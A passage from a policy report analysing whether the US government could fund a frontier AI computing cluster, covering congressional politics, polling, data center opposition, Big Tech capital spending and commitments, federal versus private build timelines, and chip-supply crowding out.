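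A smaller group wants to slow AI down or ban its most advanced forms. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would make today's AI illegal. If that is right, a federal frontier run would be illegal too, unless the law exempted the government.

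The Sanders–Casar bill has not become law, and Trump would almost certainly veto it. Casar has said that one priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI systems that build better versions of themselves. That ban could also restrict a national project, since a government lab trying to catch up would want to use AI for its own research.

Even without enough votes for a ban, this group could affect a spending bill. If ten Democratic senators voted against a federal cluster, its supporters would need 16 Republicans instead of six. Supporters might win back some of the ten by attaching strict safety rules or having the federal project replace private ones. Sanders also wants the public to own part of the leading AI companies, so he does not oppose every public role in AI. But a project that replaced private training would face fierce resistance from the companies and most Republicans.

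### What polls have asked

There appears to be no widely reported national poll on whether Congress should spend tens of billions of dollars on government-owned AI computing, or whether the government should train a frontier model. Polls on related questions give only indirect evidence, and the three below date from 2025, before much of the recent political argument about AI.

| Pollster | Sample and date | Question | Result |
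|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, with the Special Competitive Studies Project | 3,128 adults, April–May 2025 | Keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop faster |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, September–October 2025 | When, if ever, should developers build superhuman AI? | 64% not until it is proven safe, or never |
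| Heatmap | about 3,700 registered voters, August 2025 | Support or oppose a data center near your home? | 44% support, 42% oppose |

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its result deserves more caution. Gallup's poll also found that 79 percent thought it important that the United States have more advanced AI than other countries. People who want their country to lead may still object to a rushed national project, and none of these questions mentioned a cost. Asking about staying ahead of China would probably show more support for federal spending than asking about buying $100 billion of Nvidia's chips each year.

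Congress may not need majority public support to fund a training run. The historian Roger Launius found that in polls throughout the 1960s, 45 to 60 percent of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. Congress still paid for the Moon landing, because its leaders thought the contest with the Soviet Union was important and because few voters chose candidates based on NASA's budget. Data centers could be riskier for politicians, because voters who live near one may blame it for noise and higher electricity bills.

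### Data centers near homes and bases

Local opposition was already stopping or delaying private data centers in 2025. Data Center Watch, a tracker run by an AI security company, counted $98 billion of projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between late March and June of that year. In August, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data center after residents objected to its use of water and power. By April 2026, E&E News reported that states that once competed for data centers were having second thoughts.

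Building on federal land would avoid some of these fights, because cities generally can't apply their zoning rules to the government's own buildings. In October 2025 the Air Force offered companies more than 3,000 acres for AI data centers on five bases, including Davis-Monthan in Tucson. A data center on a base would still need power lines across other people's land and electricity from the same grid as its neighbors, so residents would have much the same complaints.

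In June 2026, House appropriators added language to the defense spending bill requiring scrutiny of data centers proposed on military installations, according to *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026). The committee then approved the $1.07 trillion bill by 34 votes to 27. Scrutiny is much milder than a ban and might only delay a project by a few months. But Republicans controlled the committee, and its members usually look after the military's interests. If they want a closer look at data centers on bases, the government cannot assume a federal cluster would be welcome there, even when the Pentagon owns the land.

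## Government and private firms compared on speed and scale

Private data centers need the same chips and power lines as federal ones and face the same local opposition, but their owners don't need a vote in Congress. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, expect their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, now mostly data centers and the chips inside them) to total $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. That is about 2.2 percent of US GDP, compared with 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project at its peak, although the companies spend some of the money abroad.

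### What the companies spend

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) is the source for the plans below. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) is the source for Microsoft's quarterly spending.

| Company | 2026 plan in January ($bn) | 2026 plan in October ($bn) | Spent July–September ($bn) | Guidance for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 | "meaningfully more" |
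| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 | "increase significantly" |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 170 | 45.2 | faster growth from January to June |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 | continued heavy investment |
| Total | over 630 | 720–740 | 210.2 | |

None of these statements about 2027 includes a dollar figure. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion between them. S&P Global forecasts that spending across the technology sector will be $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

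These totals overstate what any company spends on frontier AI. Amazon's cloud unit accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion in the third quarter, and the rest covered items such as warehouses. The spending is also spread across many sites. Microsoft opened 24 data centers in a single quarter, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a report on its results. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion over more than one year, equal to 16 percent of its 2026 spending plan. A $500 million training run would be about 0.2 percent of that plan.

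### What they have promised to spend

Companies have promised far more than they have spent. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) defines a purchase commitment as a signed promise to pay for equipment that the supplier has not yet delivered. It is the private counterpart of a federal obligation, while capital expenditure is closer to an outlay.

Alphabet spent $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026. At the end of September it had $924.4 billion in purchase commitments and another $130.5 billion in leases that had not started (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). It had also guaranteed $98.5 billion of other companies' data center and power equipment costs, which it will pay only if those companies can't. Meta's commitments exceed $800 billion. Slightly less than half is for data center leases that have not started, with payments spread over as long as 30 years,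 according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026, *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元*). Together with Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, the two companies have committed more than $3 trillion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*).

That $3 trillion is not comparable to a one-year appropriation, because some of it falls due in the 2050s, Alphabet's share includes video rights, and the companies don't all count commitments the same way.

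The AI labs mostly rent their computing, so their spending commitments are largely to these same companies. Anthropic has committed at least $389.9 billion, according to its stock market listing prospectus, as described in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026). It must pay Amazon at least $110 billion of that over ten years and Microsoft $44.9 billion over six and a half, however much computing it uses. Anthropic's total commitments are roughly eight times its annualized revenue in May 2026. Amazon has also invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may add up to $15 billion more. Adding Anthropic's commitments to Amazon's capital expenditure would count much of the same computing twice.

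OpenAI's figures have been less stable. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that it had commitments worth about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later, CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of computing costs by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the lower one may not mean a cut of more than half, but the difference suggests that outsiders should treat such totals as plans. xAI is even harder to assess because it became part of SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX's AI business also sells computing to rivals and is among the suppliers Anthropic has promised to pay.

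### How a company commits $10 billion

A cloud company that wants a $10 billion cluster needs its staff to find a site and a chip supplier, and its board to approve the spending. Boards of large companies usually approve an annual capital plan and let executives sign contracts within it, so directors may vote separately only on the biggest deals. They can meet within days if a supplier has scarce chips to sell. The company doesn't have to invite rival bids, and a losing supplier can't file a protest that stops the work. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can settle the matter himself because he controls most of the shareholder votes.

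Executives then sign contracts for chips, construction and power equipment. The company pays most of the money later, as suppliers deliver, and may not have earned all of it when it signs. Unlike a federal agency, a company needs only suppliers and lenders who believe it will be able to pay.

Technology companies revise their spending plans every three months. Amazon raised its 2026 figure by $20 billion between January and July, which is about two-thirds of what the Pentagon wanted for its AI Arsenal. In July Meta (2026) forecast $130 billion to $145 billion, and in October it raised the lower end by $5 billion. But even companies with plenty of money and no procurement rules sometimes have to wait for computing capacity. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because some outside suppliers were late, and it now expects that capacity in the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元*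 (2026).

Investors are the main check on this spending. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, and its shares initially dropped 5 percent when it reported the figure. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter exceeded the cash from its business, so it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, according to Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. The $41.1 billion it raised in three months was almost as much as the Pentagon's $46 billion request for AI computing.

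Companies can also build with outside investors' money. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own most of Hyperion, a giant data center that Meta is building in Louisiana. The joint venture sold about $27 billion in bonds, and Meta will rent the site from 2029 under a four-year lease that it can extend to 20 years. If Meta leaves early, it must compensate the bondholders for any loss. 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Wall Street Journal, puts the initial lease at about $12.3 billion and notes that Meta doesn't record it as a debt until it starts paying rent. The budget rules on long leases would make this kind of financing much harder for a federal agency.

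### From decision to operation

New Carlisle is the best private project for judging speed because it is close to the size a federal project would need. Indiana officials announced in April 2024 that Amazon would spend $11 billion there, on what was then mostly farmland. Within 18 months, by the end of October 2025, Anthropic was using the site's first buildings, and Amazon said it had almost 500,000 of its own AI chips running there and at connected sites.

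The project took longer than the interval between its announcement and October 2025. Amazon must have decided to build months before the announcement, since it needed land and a power supplier first, and the site kept growing after October 2025 toward its present 1.1 gigawatts. But federal schedules don't start when an official first has the idea either.

xAI moved faster in Memphis in 2024. By its own account it took 122 days to set up a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips called Colossus. It used an empty appliance factory and ran gas turbines on the site because the local grid could not supply enough power at first. The cluster needed about 150 megawatts, roughly a seventh of New Carlisle's capacity. Hyperion shows that private projects can be slow too. Meta announced it in December 2024, so more than four years will pass before its lease begins, though some of the computers may start earlier.

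### All the cases together

The table's amounts are in nominal dollars. Each is usually the amount committed in a single decision, but JEDI's is a ceiling on orders, and those for Genesis and Operation Warp Speed are programme totals.

| Case | Sum ($bn) | Proposal to law | Law to first award | First award to working result | Legal route | New money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.8 | no law needed at first | contractors already at work | 31 months | Army appropriations | not at first |
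| Apollo | 5.25 | under 3 months | same month | 95 months | annual bills | yes |
| Super Collider | 0.64 | 32 months | contractor already hired | never | annual bills | yes |
| Bank rescue, 2008 | 700 | 13 days | 25 days | immediate | emergency law | yes |
| CARES Act | 1,700 | 8 days | 7 days | immediate | emergency law | yes |
| Operation Warp Speed (Moderna) | 18 | 8 days | 20 days | 8 months | emergency laws | yes |
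| CHIPS Act | 52.7 | 26 months | 25 months | 9 months, for a plant already begun | supplemental | yes |
| JEDI and its replacement | 10 | existing funds | 15 months from call for bids | 37 months | annual bills | no |
| Frontier | 0.6 | existing funds | 13 months from call for bids | 37 months | annual bills | no |
| Lux | part of 1 | existing funds | not public | 13 months | partnership | partly private |
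| 2025 law, defense part | 156 | 129 days | 5 months, for the same law's AI awards | – | reconciliation | yes |
| Fiscal 2026 defense act | 839 | 9 months | – | – | annual bill | mostly renewed |
| Genesis Mission | 0.6 | existing funds | under 3 weeks from the order | – | executive order | less than half |
| Intel stake | 8.9 | existing funds | 5 days from deal to payment | – | amended contract | no |
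| Pentagon AI computing | 46 | none after 7 months | – | – | reconciliation | yes |
| Iran war request | 87.6 | none after 5 months | – | – | supplemental | yes |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | 35 | none needed | – | 18 months from announcement | company decision | private |
| xAI, Colossus | about 4 (estimate) | none needed | – | 4 months | company decision | private |

The quick first awards went to organizations that were already operating, often ones officials knew. The CHIPS office also had funding available, but it first had to write its procedures and negotiate over new plants.

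Existing funds moved within weeks, but they did not exceed about $9 billion in any peacetime case. Larger sums needed a law, which took from eight days to more than two years to pass. Apollo is the encouraging exception, because Congress acted in under three months without the pressure of a financial crash or an epidemic, though it provided only a first installment.

No federal case in the table both spent as much on a single site as New Carlisle and had it working within two years. The Manhattan Project came closest, adjusted for inflation, but it drew on the Army's budget during a world war.

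### A $100 billion decision in January 2027

Suppose a president decides in early January 2027 to spend $100 billion on one AI effort and asks Congress for the money within days. Each route has a fast and a slow date. For a new cluster, the fast dates are based on an assumed 18 months of construction after the first contract, as at New Carlisle, and the slow dates on the 37 months that Frontier took.

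| Route | First contract, fast | First contract, slow | Working cluster, fast | Working cluster, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual bill | April 2027 | September 2029 | October 2028 | October 2032 |
| Reconciliation | November 2027 | August 2031 | May 2029 | September 2034 |
| Supplemental | February 2027 | April 2031 | August 2028 | May 2034 |
| Existing authority, a few billion dollars only | February 2027 | April 2028 | February 2027, if rented | May 2031 |

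The fast date for the annual bill is based on Apollo and is possible only because the 2027 bills are so late. Appropriators could add the AI money to those bills if Congress passes them around 19 March, when the stopgap that House appropriators proposed would end. They would have to find $100 billion in about ten weeks, in bills whose totals they have already argued over for months, so this is unlikely without strong support from both parties. The slow date assumes that getting from proposal to construction money takes 32 months, as it did for the Super Collider, and that a contractor is ready to start.

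Reconciliation would need a deal between Trump and the new Democratic majorities. If the House adopted a budget resolution at the end of January and Congress then took 129 days to finish the law, as it did in 2025, the law would pass in June. The first AI awards under the 2025 law came five months after it passed. In the slow case, the parties fail to agree, and the project waits for a new president whose party wins full control in the 2028 elections. The law then passes in July 2029, the same point in the presidential term as the 2025 law, and officials take as long to make an award as the CHIPS office did.

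A supplemental appropriation has both the earliest date for a new cluster and one of the latest. The early date is based on the bank rescue, which went from a draft bill to payments in 38 days, and the late date on the CHIPS Act, which took 51 months to reach its first award for a commercial plant. The speed would probably depend on whether members of Congress believed there was an emergency.

The Pentagon could transfer at most $6 billion in fiscal 2026, so existing authority can't supply $100 billion, but it could cover the rent on a company's finished cluster for one frontier run. Under a stopgap funding bill, lawyers would have to fit the lease into an existing programme. If a company agreed and the government had staff who could use the computers, officials moving at the speed of the first Genesis awards could sign the lease within three weeks and start using the cluster the same month.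 The slow estimate assumes a contest followed by lawsuits, as happened with the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract.

The slow dates for a working cluster are probably too pessimistic, because Frontier had to wait for AMD to finish its chips, while an AI programme could buy chips already on sale. A more ordinary course than either extreme would take nine months to pass a law, as with the fiscal 2026 defense act, and five more to sign a contract. The first contract would then come in March 2028 and the cluster would be running in September 2029, eight months after the president has left office. A company that announced the same cluster in January 2027 and built at Amazon's pace would have it running in July 2028.

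The fastest supplemental appropriation is only a month slower than that company, so Congress can act almost as fast as a board of directors. Ordinarily, though, its votes and the contract would take the government 14 months.

### Could the government outspend the companies?

Washington can outspend any single firm. Amazon's planned spending for 2026 is about 0.7 percent of GDP, less than the 0.8 percent that NASA received at its peak. If Congress wanted to match Amazon, the Treasury could borrow the money, and emergency laws have provided several times as much within two weeks.

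The government outspending all four companies combined is much less plausible. The companies may spend $1 trillion in 2027, more than Congress provided for the Pentagon in the 2026 annual act. At their recent pace, they spend $100 billion in about 44 days. If they spend $1 trillion a year from January 2027, they will have spent about $1.6 trillion by August 2028, the earliest a new federal cluster might be running. The president's $100 billion would be about 6 percent of that.

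A federal project could plausibly have the largest cluster in the world for a time, even though the private sector would have far more computing overall. The companies divide their money among many sites and use much of their computing to serve customers, while the president in this example wants one effort. $100 billion would buy two to three gigawatts, based on the price Nvidia's chief executive gave in 2025 and the lower price per gigawatt at New Carlisle. At a single site, that would be at least as large as the first stage of Hyperion, which Meta expects to reach two gigawatts by 2030. The project would keep its lead only as long as Congress kept paying for newer chips.

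The firms' claim to move sooner is stronger. They are building now and can add $20 billion to a plan without outside approval. But they might have to stop, since three of the four had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, and a company will find it harder to sell new shares if its share price falls far enough. In that case, a government that can borrow while investors are frightened has an advantage, though its own interest costs are rising.

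The government's advantage comes mainly from being able to borrow without showing lenders that the cluster will earn anything. A company needs some prospect of revenue, which is why so much of its computing serves customers. The difference in interest rates matters less. A company as strong as Alphabet probably pays less than one percentage point more than the Treasury, so the government would save under $1 billion a year on $100 billion of borrowing.

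A government agency without customers could use every chip for one run or for research with no commercial value, such as classified work or long safety tests. But it would depend on Congress to fund its running costs every year.

Pooling the companies' computing, which Berg and Ho counted on, could matter more than either. No company can do that, because its rivals would refuse and antitrust law might forbid it. Even if the government got the companies' consent or found the legal power to compel them, linking clusters hundreds of miles apart into one training system would be a serious engineering problem.

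### More chips or higher prices?

When chip factories are already full, federal orders mostly take chips from private buyers, which economists call crowding out.

How far government chip purchases displace other buyers depends on how strongly sellers and those buyers respond to higher prices. If a 1 percent price increase raises output by *s* percent and cuts other buyers' purchases by *d* percent, then a share *d* / (*s* + *d*) of the chips the government buys comes from other buyers, and the rest is new production.

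Suppose the government orders chips equal to a tenth of the market. In the first year, factories can barely expand, so assume *s* is 0.25 and *d* is 1. The price rises by 8 percent, output grows by 2 percent and private purchases fall by 8 percent. Four in five federal chips would otherwise have gone to private buyers. After several years, once new factories have opened, *s* might be 2. The price then rises by only 3.3 percent, and the share of federal chips diverted from private buyers falls to one in three. These values of *s* and *d* are invented, but the pattern should hold for any product whose factories take years to build.

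The evidence from 2026 points toward the first-year case. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply." Chipmakers can already see $3 trillion in commitments from five customers. Another $100 billion would be unlikely to persuade them to build a factory they would not have built anyway.

Whether crowding out is a drawback depends on the purpose. If the president wants the government to have more computing than the companies, taking chips from them both increases the government's supply and reduces theirs. If the aim is for the United States to stay ahead of China, moving chips from Microsoft to the Department of Energy gains little unless the department uses them better or concentrates them in a larger run. The companies would pay higher prices for the remaining chips, and some of the $100 billion would become extra profit for Nvidia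 and the makers of memory chips.

Federal money could add more by paying for power plants and transmission lines, which add capacity no matter who uses them. Ordering chips now for delivery in 2030 would also do more than demanding delivery next year, because suppliers would have time to expand. However, Congress would have to provide the money long before anyone saw a result.

All this assumes that private demand stays high. If investors lost patience with negative cash flow and the companies cancelled orders, chipmakers would have spare capacity and cloud companies would have clusters to rent. Federal purchases would then keep factories busy without taking much from other buyers, and $100 billion would buy more computing. It would also be an awkward time to ask Congress for the money, since many members would see the spending as a bailout.
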